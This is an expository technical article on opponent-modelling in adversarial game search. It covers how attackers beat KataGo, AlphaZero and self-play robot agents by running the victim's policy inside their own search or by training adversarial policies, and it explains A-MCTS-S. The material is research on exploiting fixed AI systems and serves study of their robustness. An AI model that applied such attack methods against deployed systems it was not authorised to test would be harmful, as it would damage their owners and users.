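# Attackers that simulate their victim while planning: opponent modelling inside adversarial search

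## Game search, best responses and what an attacker can see

An attacker that plans ahead against an AI system has to assume something about how the system will reply. It can assume the best possible reply, or it can predict what this particular system will do and plan around the prediction. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) took the second approach, training a program to play the board game Go against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. Their program predicted KataGo's moves by running KataGo's neural network inside its own look-ahead, and it won 97.3% of 1,000 games.

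The attacking program is nevertheless a poor Go player. One of the paper's authors, a novice, beat its strongest version by 36.5 points playing black and by 65.5 playing white. The team also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ended up at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. General strength cannot explain its wins over KataGo, since KataGo would beat nearly anyone who beats this program. The comparison is imperfect because the program's look-ahead still predicted KataGo's moves when it played humans. Wang and colleagues conjecture that an accurate model of its human opponents would not have helped it much, because the attack is already weaker against other versions of KataGo.

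Here, the attacker is the player or program that plans against a particular AI system, and the victim is that system. Unless stated otherwise, the victim does not change during the attack. This is the common case, in which a trained model runs with fixed weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts).

### Perfect play and best responses

Go is a two-player zero-sum game: whatever one player gains, the other loses. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each position. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set out the standard definitions for such games. Write $v(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for player 1's average result when player 1 follows policy $\pi_1$ and player 2 follows $\pi_2$. A cautious player 1 looks for the policy whose worst case is least bad, and a cautious player 2 does the same from the other side. In a two-player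 zero-sum game the two calculations meet at a single number:

$$\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} v(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} v(\pi_1,\pi_2) = v^*$$

This number $v^*$ is the minimax value of the game, the result under perfect play. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by switching alone. In these games, a pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both are minimax policies.

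A minimax policy can fail to exploit a predictable opponent, as rock-paper-scissors shows. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the minimax value is 0, and the policy that secures it picks each option a third of the time. Against someone who always picks rock, this policy wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties the rest, so its average score is still 0. A player who knows the opponent will pick rock can pick paper and win every round.

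Always picking paper is the best response here: the policy that does best against one given, fixed opponent policy. Exploitability measures how much a best response gains beyond the value of the game. For a policy $\pi_1$,

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_1) = v^* - \min_{\pi_2} v(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

which is 1 for the player who always picks rock and 0 for the player who mixes evenly. (Timbers and colleagues average the quantity over both seats, because a policy may be weaker in one of them.) Someone who leans only mildly towards rock, picking it half the time and the other two a quarter each, has an exploitability of 0.25. The best response to this mild lean is still to pick paper every single time, and a player who does that is as easy to beat as the one who always picks rock. Best responses need not be good general policies. A program that beats KataGo and loses to beginners looks odd on a ranking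 table, but it is quite ordinary by the standards of this small game.

Computing an exact best response requires searching the entire game tree. According to Timbers and colleagues, this is barely feasible for a restricted form of two-player poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points. Go has around $10^{170}$, so nobody will compute an exact best response for it. Attacks are practical because fixing one player's policy makes that player part of the environment, which turns the game into a single-agent problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, can then look for a good response. Any response it finds sets a lower bound on exploitability, since an exact best response must do at least as well.

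Exploitability is a rather blunt measure of quality. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is maximally exploitable, as is a program that always resigns, though only the second is useless. They therefore propose also considering how hard the exploit is to learn. Wang and colleagues similarly consider the attacker's computation alongside its win rate, because otherwise one could "attack" KataGo by training a better Go player for longer. Training their attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train the KataGo network it beat.

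### How an AlphaZero-style program chooses a move

For decades game programs chose moves by minimax search. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces the design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The program looks ahead as far as possible, tries every move, scores the resulting positions and assumes that each side picks what is best for itself. Programs built this way mastered chess. Progress in Go came from a different method, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which appeared in 2006 and samples some continuations instead of trying all of them. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined MCTS with neural networks, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by four games to one.

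*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, the version of the design that matters here. AlphaZero has a single neural network with two outputs. Given a position, the policy head produces a probability for each possible move, and the value head estimates the final result. The program can play by picking moves from the policy head alone, but search makes it much stronger.

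MCTS grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. It starts from the current position and chooses moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. It adds that position, runs the network on it, and passes the value estimate back up to every position along the path. Each round of this is called a visit, and the number of visits before each move is played measures how much a player searches. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

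Everything depends on how the walk chooses its next step. KataGo's rule, as given by Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, is to step to the child position $i$ with the highest score:

$$\text{PUCT}_i = q_i + k \, p_i \, \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1 + n_i}$$

$q_i$ is the average of the value estimates for all the positions explored so far at and below $i$, so it favours moves that have turned out well. The rest is a bonus for exploration. $p_i$ is the policy head's probability for the move, and it steers the search towards moves that look promising before any look-ahead. $n_i$, the number of visits to $i$ so far, is in the denominator, so the bonus shrinks as the move is visited more. The square root of $n$, the total visits to all the alternatives, slowly raises the bonus of moves that are rarely visited. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same two pressures, towards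 moves the network rates highly and towards moves the search has not tried. The constant $k$, which Wu sets at 1.1, sets the weight of the bonus relative to the average.

For example, suppose values run from 0 to 1 and there are two legal moves. Move A has a policy probability of 0.7, 80 visits and an average value of 0.55. Move B has a probability of 0.3, 20 visits and an average value of 0.52. A's score is 0.55 plus a bonus of about 0.10, and B's is 0.52 plus about 0.16, so the next visit goes to B even though A has the higher probability and average value. If B's average stays the same, six more visits shrink its bonus enough for the search to return to A. If those visits find good results, B's average rises and the search keeps visiting B.

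The network guides the search and learns from its results. The program plays games against itself, choosing both sides' moves by search. The policy head then learns to imitate the search's visit distribution, and the value head learns to predict the winner.

KataGo is Wu's open-source program of this type. It learned Go from self-play, without human games, and anyone can download its trained networks. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than 128 visits per move. In the 1,000 games, it used 4,096 visits per move.

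A program trained by self-play can still be exploitable. Weaknesses that come up during self-play become training data, but a real training run visits only a tiny part of a game as large as Go. The proofs that self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium apply only to idealised forms of it.

### The opponent inside the tree

The walk down the tree passes through the opponent's turns as well as the searcher's, and something has to choose the opponent's moves. Ordinary MCTS uses the same rule with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues write it out. With $q_i$ measured from the searcher's side, the search steps, at the opponent's turn, to the child that minimises

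$$q_i - k \, p_i \, \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1 + n_i}$$

The opponent in the tree tries to minimise the searcher's result and explores in the same way the searcher does. Both $q_i$ and $p_i$ still come from the searcher's own network, so this opponent is a copy of the searcher playing the other side, with the same estimates of which moves are likely and which positions are lost.

As the search continues, its visits concentrate on the replies that look worst for the searcher, so those replies dominate the average. The result resembles minimax with the network's evaluations in place of true values, but the two handle errors differently. Silver and colleagues point out that minimax carries its largest evaluation error up to the root, whereas averaging over many positions lets errors partly cancel.

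In self-play, a search can correctly model the opponent as a copy of itself, because the opponent is the same program. Against a different opponent, the copy can be too strong or too weak. Suppose a move sets a trap with exactly one good answer. The search finds that answer, sends most of its visits there, and drops the trap as its average value falls. If the real opponent would find the answer only one time in a hundred, the trap may have been the best move on the board, but the ordinary selection rule doesn't account for the opponent's chance of missing the answer. The copy can be too weak when the attacker itself starts out weak. The attacker of Wang and colleagues began with a randomly initialised network much smaller than KataGo's. If it had used that network to predict KataGo's moves, it would have planned against a beginner. Wang and colleagues instead used KataGo's own network at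 the victim's turns.

### Levels of access

Whether an attacker can do that depends on what it can see. An attacker with white-box access can see the victim's weights. One with grey-box access can't see the weights, but can run the victim's network on any input and read the output. One with black-box access sees only the victim's behaviour, which in Go means the moves the victim plays.

Usage varies, which matters when comparing results. The definitions above follow Wang and colleagues, who use grey-box for an attacker that can run KataGo's network but do nothing else. That attacker would be black-box under the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)) and under *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024)), because both count querying a model and observing its outputs as black-box access. NIST reserves grey-box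 for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters.

Their distinction is more useful for an attacker that searches, because its tree consists mostly of positions that will never occur in the game. At 600 visits per move, the usual setting for the KataGo attacker, it needs predictions of the victim's replies throughout that tree before it plays even one move. Someone who can only play games against KataGo sees one reply at a time, and only to the current position on the board.

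KataGo's weights are public, but Wang and colleagues chose not to give their attacker white-box access. That ruled out copying the victim's weights, so the attacker's network started from random ones.

### Two ways of being opaque

People call AI systems opaque for largely unrelated reasons. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* similarly distinguishes the opacity inherent in machine learning from deliberate corporate or state secrecy, and adds a third kind, which comes from the onlooker's technical illiteracy.

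An attacker can simulate its victim without understanding it, because simulating a network only requires running it. The attack on KataGo succeeded before Wang and colleagues investigated why the network misjudges the positions in which it loses. They compared its internal activity on pairs of nearly identical positions and found a few channels in its 26th layer that respond very differently to the two positions. They present this as a lead for further work, well short of an explanation.

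An attacker without access to the victim's network cannot put it into a search tree, however well its owners may understand it. Timbers and colleagues could attack a privately held replica of AlphaZero because they had the replica. Wang and colleagues later wanted to know how strong it was but could not play against it, so they estimated its strength by chaining together published ratings of older programs and of Lee Sedol. Their estimates ranged from somewhere in the world's top 300 human players to slightly superhuman.

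## Searching against a model of the opponent instead of a perfect opponent

In 1993, long before neural networks could play Go, two research groups in Haifa and Maastricht independently developed what became known as opponent-model search. It differs from minimax only at the opponent's turns, where it assumes the opponent will play the move that a model of them predicts instead of the move that is worst for the searcher.

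In an example game, the attacker chooses between moves A and B, and the victim then chooses between two replies. The attacker's payoff ranges from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| Attacker's move | Payoff if the victim replies correctly | Payoff if the victim errs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Minimax picks A, because A guarantees 0.5 and B guarantees only 0.1. But suppose the attacker knows that this victim errs 10% of the time after A and 80% of the time after B. The average payoffs are then

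$$A:\; 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.51 \qquad B:\; 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 1.0 = 0.82$$

B is a trap that this victim usually falls into, and minimax never sets it.

To benefit from the victim's mistakes, the attacker has to know where this particular victim goes wrong. Knowing only that the victim is fallible would not help. If the victim errs with the same probability $e$ after either move, A is worth $0.5 + 0.1e$ and B is worth $0.1 + 0.9e$, so B is better only when $e$ is above one half, and few opponents err that often. *Searching with Opponent Models* (Donkers, 2003), a doctoral thesis that reviews and tests these methods, describes a 1983 proposal by Reibman and Ballard along these lines. Their formula always makes a better reply more likely than a worse one, so with two replies the error probability stays below one half and the attacker never plays B.

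### Two evaluation functions in one search

A classical program uses an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is winning, to score the positions where its search stops. Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues in the Maastricht group (1993) modelled an opponent by its evaluation function. They assumed that the opponent was fallible and tried to anticipate its errors, accepting that their moves might not be optimal in the minimax sense. In their analysis, an impetuous opponent has the same handicap as one who searches less deeply.

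In the formulation that Donkers gives, the search uses two evaluation functions: $V_0$, the attacker's own, and $V_{op}$, the victim's. Both score positions from the attacker's side, so the attacker wants a high number and the victim a low one. An ordinary minimax search with $V_{op}$ gives every position in the tree a value $v_{op}$, which predicts the victim's replies. The attacker's value for a position $h$ is then

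$$v_0(h)=\begin{cases}\max_m v_0(h+m) & \text{at the attacker's turn}\\[2pt] v_0(h+m^*),\;\; m^*=\arg\min_m v_{op}(h+m) & \text{at the victim's turn}\\[2pt] V_0(h) & \text{where the search stops}\end{cases}$$

where $h+m$ is the position after move $m$. The victim's function picks the reply and the attacker's function scores the result. After B, for instance, the victim might score the two positions at 0.4 and 0.3 where the attacker scores them at 0.1 and 1.0. The victim goes for the position it scores at 0.3, and the attacker values B at 1.0. In this form the search predicts a single reply and treats it as certain, so it cannot represent a victim who errs 80% of the time.

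The Haifa group's algorithm, M\*, is more general. Carmel and Markovitch (1994), in *The M\* Algorithm*, define a player as an evaluation function, a search depth and a model of the opponent, which is itself a player. With no opponent model, M\* is ordinary minimax, and with one level of modelling it is opponent-model search. Further levels represent an opponent who also models the attacker.

Simulating an opponent's search takes extra computation. The most direct version of M\* calls itself again for each level of modelling, so the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of levels. A second version goes through the tree once, carrying one value per level. Both lose some of the benefit of pruning, which lets minimax programs skip branches that cannot affect the result. Pruning relies on the two sides having exactly opposite interests, and this no longer holds when they have different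 evaluation functions. Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search*, showed that M\* cannot prune at all in the general case, and proved a condition under which it can. The extra computation is manageable with a single opponent model. On random game trees, Donkers's better implementation needed two to four times as many evaluations as pruned minimax, which is usually no more than the work of searching one move further ahead.

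### Results with a correct model

In the first experiments, Carmel and Markovitch tested M\* at checkers, with one level of modelling and a correct model of the opponent. According to Donkers, it beat minimax by a small but statistically significant margin. The margin grew when the opponent searched less deeply or evaluated positions less well, and shrank when both players had more computation. Gao and colleagues later tried a version for Othello that exploits an opponent with a shorter look-ahead. It gained at most 4%, and there were too few games for the gain to be statistically significant.

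Donkers's own tests went worse, including a set using Lines of Action, a board game in which each player tries to join all of their pieces into one group. The modelling player had the opponent's exact evaluation function and unlimited time. In one pairing, with both sides looking five moves ahead, ordinary minimax beat the opponent 42–18, while opponent-model search lost 14–46 with the same evaluation functions and 30 starting positions.

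Donkers attributes the collapse largely to errors in the searcher's own evaluation. A search that maximises against predicted replies tends to choose the positions it overrates most. Suppose the attacker values the position after B at 1.0 when it is really worth 0.05. Minimax happens to protect the attacker from this mistake, because its imagined opponent uses the attacker's evaluation too and avoids the position. The real victim does not share the mistake and willingly enters the position. The attacker mistakes the victim's good judgement for a blunder and plays towards that position.

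To remove this source of error, Donkers tested the method on a chess ending, king and queen against king and rook. The modelling program played the losing side, with a database that gave the true value of every position, and again had the opponent's exact evaluation function. From one starting position, it held out for up to 42.2 moves on average, against 37.4 without the model. From another, it lasted 40.3 moves without the model, and adding the model made most results worse. Each setting had only 20 games, but even a perfect evaluation evidently did not make the method reliable.

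A third game, the East African board game bao, showed how exact the prediction has to be. Here Donkers played 400 games per setting against opponents who looked six moves ahead. With the best of the five evaluation functions tested:

| Method | Score out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Minimax, 6 moves ahead | 287 |
| Opponent-model search, 6 moves ahead | 256 |
| The same, simulating the opponent's full search depth | 299 |
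| The same, with the player's own search at 8 moves | 321 |
| Minimax, 8 moves ahead | 314 |

The second row is low partly because the search predicts the opponent's reply by looking less far ahead than the opponent does when choosing it. After its own first move, a six-move search has only five moves left to predict the reply, while the opponent will look six moves ahead. Knowing the opponent's evaluation function does not make up for the missing move. Once Donkers simulated the opponent's full search depth, the model helped, though two extra moves of ordinary look-ahead helped more.

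### The cost of a wrong prediction

All these players had at least the right evaluation function for their opponent. Real attackers have to estimate. If the victim's true error rate after B is $e$, then B beats A only when

$$0.1 + 0.9e > 0.51, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad e > \frac{0.41}{0.9} \approx 0.46$$

An attacker who estimates that the victim will miss the right reply to B 80% of the time can be off by a fair amount and still gain from playing B. If the true rate is 50%, B still averages 0.55. At 30% it averages only 0.37, and the attacker would have done better to ignore the model and play A. Against a victim who always finds the right reply, B yields 0.1, while A secures at least 0.5. Switching from A to B therefore raises the attacker's own exploitability from 0 to 0.4, and an opponent who knows which model the attacker trusts can prepare the reply to B in advance.

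Iida and colleagues called the two sides of this trade-off possible gain and risk. In Donkers's account, the possible gain is the value that the search predicts minus the minimax value, and the risk is what the player loses, relative to minimax, if the opponent shares the player's own evaluation and plays accordingly. When the search treats the error after B as certain, the possible gain is 0.5 and the risk is 0.4. In 1992, Jansen found that speculating on errors helps only if the predictions are fairly accurate and the opponent errs neither too rarely nor too often. In Carmel and Markovitch's experiments, using inaccurate models also harmed performance.

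One response is to get a better model. Carmel and Markovitch wrote an algorithm that infers an opponent's search depth and evaluation function from its past moves. After few examples, its model agreed almost perfectly with a fixed opponent, provided the learner's list of features included every feature the opponent used. With an unfamiliar opponent, there is no guarantee that the list is complete.

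Another is to speculate less. Carmel and Markovitch's variant M\*-epsilon uses a known bound on the model's error to treat each of the opponent's evaluations as a range. A wider range rules out fewer replies, and with an unlimited range the algorithm behaves like minimax. Donkers tested a stricter rule in bao, where the player uses the model only to choose among moves that minimax rates as equal. Such a player would always choose A in the tree above. It still beat plain minimax with all five evaluation functions, by 2 to 53 points out of 400, because minimax often rates moves as equal in bao.

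### Hedging across several models

An attacker who is unsure of the victim can also plan against several models at once. Donkers, Uiterwijk and van den Herik, in *Probabilistic Opponent-Model Search*, gave each of several opponent types $\omega_i$ a probability. Each type is a minimax player with its own evaluation function. At the victim's turn, the search works out which reply each type would choose and averages the results:

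$$v_0(h) = \sum_m \Pr(m \mid h)\, v_0(h+m), \qquad \Pr(m \mid h) = \sum_i \Pr(\omega_i)\Pr(m \mid \omega_i, h)$$

One opponent type always uses the attacker's own evaluation function, which restores some of minimax's protection against overrated positions. In the tree, B has a value of 0.82 if a perfect player gets a weight of 20% and a type that always errs after B gets 80%.

Planning against a mixture of evaluation functions worked better than planning against a single model of the opponent. In the lines-of-action tests, Donkers weighted the player's own evaluation function and the opponent's true one equally. In one pairing, looking four moves ahead, the mixture won 49–11, where minimax had won 33–27 and the single model had lost 28–32. The mixture outdid minimax in two of the three pairings. At bao, Donkers played 120,000 games with a mixture of two evaluation functions, neither of them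 the opponent's. In games that started from early positions, the mixture won 44.6% with a weight of 0.8 on the player's own function, compared with 41.3% for minimax. A weight of about 0.63 predicted the opponent's moves best but won only 40.7%, possibly because the extra weight on the player's own function offset its evaluation errors. These gains also came with unlimited thinking time, and the computation needed for the mixed search rises steeply with depth.

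An attacker with fixed weights does not use what it learns along the way. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) studies planners that start with a belief over opponent types and update it after each observed action. The basic update is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the belief in each type by the probability that this type would have acted as observed, then rescales the beliefs to sum to 1.

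The tree shows why this changes the attacker's plan as well as its prediction. Suppose the attacker plays the game in this tree twice against the same victim and thinks two types of victim are equally likely. One type errs 80% of the time after B and the other 10%, while both err 10% of the time after A. The average error rate after B is 45%, which gives B an expected score of 0.505, against 0.51 for A. An attacker who plans each round separately therefore plays A twice and averages 1.02 in total, but learns nothing about the victim's type because both types err equally often after A. Playing B first lowers the expected first-round score by 0.005 but helps the attacker identify the type. If the victim errs, the attacker's belief that it faces the weak type rises to 89%, and B's expected score in the second round rises to 0.75. If the victim replies correctly, the attacker switches to A. This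 plan averages about 1.12 over the two rounds.

An exact planner includes its belief in the state of the problem, so it accounts for the value of such experiments, but computing its plan is feasible only in tiny cases. A faster planner treats its current belief as fixed, solves the resulting simpler problem, and repeats this after every observation, so it would miss the experiment with B. Zhu and Lin compared 13 planners on a task in which each agent must find its way across a shared map. The problems ranged from around 70 states with two agents to about $4.62 \times 10^{145}$ states with 50, and the other agents could be rational, malicious or copies of the planner. A simple class that they call safe agents, helped by some knowledge of the task, did well enough in most cases and needed far less computation than the elaborate planners. All of the planners assume that the other agents' policies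 are among the listed types and do not change during play.

How much an opponent model can help depends on how much the choice of moves can change the result, which varies between games. In *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games*, Eddy, Al-Husseini and Kochenderfer (2026) simulated encounters between manoeuvring satellites under 90 combinations of vehicle capabilities. When one satellite tried to catch another, the ratio of their fuel budgets decided most encounters. Against five of six evading policies, the choice of pursuing policy changed the capture probability by 10% or more in at most 15 of the 90 combinations. When one satellite guarded a protected point against an intruder able to reach it, a better guarding policy made that much difference in 56 to 74 combinations.

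### Limiting the loss

None of these mixtures limits how much the attacker can lose to an opponent outside its list of types. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling proposed the restricted Nash response, which does limit this loss. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) defines it as the player's best strategy when the opponent follows a known, fixed strategy with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ plays rationally and knows what the player believes about it. The player doesn't know which of the two it faces. A Nash equilibrium of this enlarged game contains the player's best strategy.

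The method is cautious because the rational opponent adapts to the player's plan. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the opponent may be someone who always picks rock. If the alternative were an opponent who mixed evenly whatever the player did, the player should always pick paper, however small the chance of meeting the rock player. But a rational opponent would answer constant paper with scissors. When the chance $p$ of meeting the rock player is between one third and two thirds, the restricted Nash response is to pick paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. On average, this wins 2/3 of a point per round from the rock player and loses at most 1/3 per round to anyone else, which is two thirds of constant paper's gain and one third of its maximum loss. Johanson and colleagues showed that varying $p$ gives the best available trade-offs, in that no other strategy gains more against the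 model without also being more exploitable.

The trade-off between gain and exploitability is worse in the tree. If the attacker plays B a fraction $q$ of the time and A otherwise, it gains $0.01 + 0.31q$ over the minimax value against the modelled victim, and its exploitability is $0.4q$. Each extra point of gain therefore adds about 1.3 points of exploitability. The restricted Nash response is A until $p$ reaches about 56%, and B after that. Even an attacker with a perfectly accurate model of the usual victim should therefore avoid setting the trap if it thinks there is an even chance of facing someone better.

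Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed a different method for games that the same players repeat. As Milec and colleagues summarise it, the player keeps track of what it has won from the opponent's mistakes and never risks more than that. In the tree, the attacker gains 0.1 above the minimax value when the victim errs after A, and risks 0.4 by playing B. After four such errors, which take about 40 rounds at an error rate of 10%, it has won enough to cover the full risk of playing B. It could also start sooner by playing B only some of the time. Whatever the opponent does, the attacker's average result does not fall below the minimax value. However, the method is slow to start, and an attacker who gets only one game has no winnings to risk.

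### Mistakes beyond the search depth

A depth-limited search can usually exploit only the errors an opponent makes within the depth limit, because it estimates the result beyond that limit by assuming that both sides play well. Milec and colleagues give the example of an opponent who resigns a fixed number of moves after being told "please let me win". If that number is one more than the search depth, a program that assumes optimal play beyond the limit will never use the phrase, even with a complete model of the opponent. Their own earlier method had this problem because it used its opponent model only for the first few moves. It combined restricted Nash responses with a neural network that estimated the value of optimal play past the depth limit.

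The new algorithm Adapting Beyond Depth-limit (ABD) replaces the single estimate at the search's depth limit with a table. At that point, each player picks one complete strategy for the rest of the game from a small portfolio, and the table gives the expected result for each pair. To represent a known opponent, ABD replaces that opponent's portfolio with the modelled strategy, so the values the search passes back up the tree reflect the opponent's later mistakes. Training is also easier because the network only has to learn results for a limited set of strategies. ABD takes the opponent model as given and still guards against a rational opponent through the parameter $p$. In poker and Battleship, it more than doubled the winnings from opponents whose mistakes come after the depth limit.

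## Putting the victim's policy inside the attacker's search tree

Classical methods had to assume an evaluation function for the victim and work out its replies from that. A program like KataGo has a policy head that outputs the probability of every reply, so an attacker that can run the network can use those probabilities in its own search. An attacker can also learn by trial and error instead of planning.

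### Attacks without planning

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned physical contests through self-play. In one contest, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attackers used ordinary reinforcement learning with no look-ahead. They played, received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for anything else, and adjusted their policies.

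The resulting blocker drops to the ground in a contorted pose and never stands up. The runner falls over without any contact, and the blocker wins 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker from self-play. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its real position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, although it did worse than before against the normal blocker. The adversarial blocker therefore wins through what the runner observes. Odd behaviour alone is not enough, since blockers that moved at random or applied no force won less than 1% of the time.

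The attack was less reliable in a sumo contest, where a player who falls over loses, so the attacker cannot lie down. Instead, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. In the game between a runner and a blocker, retraining the runner against the blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to around 10%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runner, and the new blocker won at least as often as the first, this time by tripping the runner.

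These attacks rely on the fact that a fixed victim is part of the environment, which leaves the attacker with a one-player problem. Let $s$ be the current state, $a$ the attacker's action and $b$ the victim's. The game itself determines $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$, the probability that state $s'$ comes next. If the victim's policy $\pi_v$ is fixed, the attacker faces

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi_v(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

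The victim's behaviour now helps determine what happens next, as friction does. This works only while the victim stays fixed, because a victim that kept learning would change $T_\alpha$ while the attacker was still adjusting to it.

The robots' attacker saw only the actions that the victim took, so it could not calculate $T_\alpha$ and had to learn from experience. In Go, everyone knows the rules, and $\pi_v$ is the only unknown on the right-hand side. An attacker that can run the victim's policy network can therefore look ahead in the one-player problem. Writing $s+a$ for the position after move $a$, the value of a position with the attacker to move is

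$$v(s) = \max_a \sum_b \pi_v(b \mid s+a)\; v(s+a+b)$$

This formula averages over $b$, whereas minimax takes the minimum. Probabilistic opponent-model search also averages over $b$, but it gets the reply probabilities from a list of assumed opponent types, while this formula gets them from the victim's own network.

### Approximate best response

Timbers and colleagues built a general planner for this one-player problem, which they call approximate best response. It is based on local best response, a poker method by Lisý and Bowling that searches a short way ahead and scores the resulting positions with a hand-written formula. Approximate best response replaces the short search with MCTS and the formula with a neural network that learns from games against the opponent.

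At the attacker's turns, the search uses the usual AlphaZero selection rule. At the opponent's turns, it queries the opponent's policy and follows the move it returns. When the search reaches a new position, the attacker's value head estimates the game's result. The value head learns only from games against this opponent, so its estimates can reflect mistakes the opponent will make many moves beyond where the search stops.

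Hidden information adds a step. A poker player's policy depends on its cards, so the attacker cannot query the policy without first supplying some cards. Before each visit, the search draws a possible hand $h$ for the opponent, with probabilities that it works out from the opponent's policy by Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(h \mid b_1,\dots,b_t) \;\propto\; \Pr(h)\prod_{j=1}^{t} \pi_v(b_j \mid h, x_j)$$

Here $b_1,\dots,b_t$ are the opponent's actions so far, and $x_j$ is everything the opponent could see, apart from its own cards, when it took action $b_j$. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to hold a king or a queen, and its policy raises 90% of the time with a king and 30% with a queen. After a raise, the chance of a king is $0.45/(0.45+0.15)$, or 75%, so three quarters of the visits start from a king. An older form of MCTS for hidden-information games does not sample from these probabilities.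 It can beat simple opponents, but does not converge to a best response however long it runs.

The calculation has to cover every hidden state that fits what the attacker has seen. In two-player Texas hold'em, the opponent can hold one of 1,225 pairs of cards before any shared cards appear, which is few enough to list. Other games have far too many hidden states to list, so Li and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to generate plausible ones. They tried it in a negotiation game where each side's preferences are private. Their search, too, treats the opponent's turns as chance events.

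The learned best response usually came close to the exact one where Timbers and colleagues could compute it. Against opponents who moved at random, it earned 95–99% of the maximum in Leduc poker, a miniature poker game, and in small versions of the card game Goofspiel and the board game Scotland Yard. Against more sensible opponents, made by stopping an equilibrium-finding algorithm after ten iterations, it earned 94.9–99.9% in Goofspiel and Scotland Yard.

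In limit hold'em, a much larger game, approximate best response earned 90% of the maximum against random play, compared with 65% for local best response. Against a player who always calls, local best response did slightly better, 99% to 97%, because its hand-written formula exactly matches such a player. In chess, the learned response was tested only against a random mover and got 90% of the reward for winning every game. Any decent chess player would beat a random mover nearly every time, so a learned response can understate how exploitable an opponent is.

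The understatement can be large. Timbers and colleagues also attacked Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit hold'em, and won about 1.26 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Lisý and Bowling had won about 4.0 using local best response restricted to checking and calling in the first two betting rounds. The comparison is loose, because Timbers and colleagues played a reconstruction of Slumbot and allowed a different set of bets. Even so, it shows that an attack with a few restrictions chosen by someone who knows the game can win more than one found by a general learning method.

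The lower bound on exploitability holds even if the attacker's search uses the wrong policy for the opponent, although a poor model of the opponent produces a weaker attacker and a looser bound. Timbers and colleagues relied on this in Go. Their search predicted AlphaZero's moves from its policy head alone, while the AlphaZero it played against used 800 search simulations per move.

Timbers and colleagues attacked two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how the value head had learned. The attacker won about 40% of its games against one version and 20% against the other. The version that was harder to exploit won only 23% of the games between the two. The attacker did much better when it started against AlphaZero with one simulation and the number was then raised in steps to 800. Timbers and colleagues report a win rate of around 90% after this change, but don't say how much search AlphaZero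 was using. Wang and colleagues, citing the same plot, give 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against 800 simulations. Even the 65%, which is the figure to compare with the earlier 20% and 40%, is a large improvement.

### How A-MCTS-S works

Wang and colleagues developed a similar method for attacking KataGo at about the same time. They call it adversarial MCTS and describe it as a hybrid of the attack on the robots and AlphaZero-style training. The basic version is A-MCTS-S, where the final S stands for "sample".

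A-MCTS-S differs from ordinary MCTS in two places. At the victim's turns, it runs the victim's network on the position and samples a move from the policy head's probabilities. If the policy head gives a move a probability of 0.2, about a fifth of the visits through that position take that move, whether it turns out well or badly for the attacker.

The other change is to the counts and averages. Each position $x$ in the tree gets a weight:

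$$w(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if it is the attacker's turn}\\ 1 & \text{if the game is over}\\ 0 & \text{if it is the victim's turn and the game goes on}\end{cases}$$

At its own turns, the attacker steps to the position $i$ with the highest score under the familiar rule, with weighted quantities:

$$\tilde q_i + k\,p_i\,\frac{\sqrt{\tilde n}}{1+\tilde n_i}$$

$\tilde n_i$ is the total weight of the positions at and below $i$, $\tilde q_i$ is the weighted average of their value estimates, and $\tilde n$ is the total weight below the current position. The probabilities $p_i$ come from the attacker's own policy head. When the search ends, the attacker picks its actual move with a probability that depends on the same weighted counts:

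$$\Pr(i) \propto \tilde n_i^{\,1/\tau}$$

A small $\tau$ makes it almost certain to play the move with the highest count.

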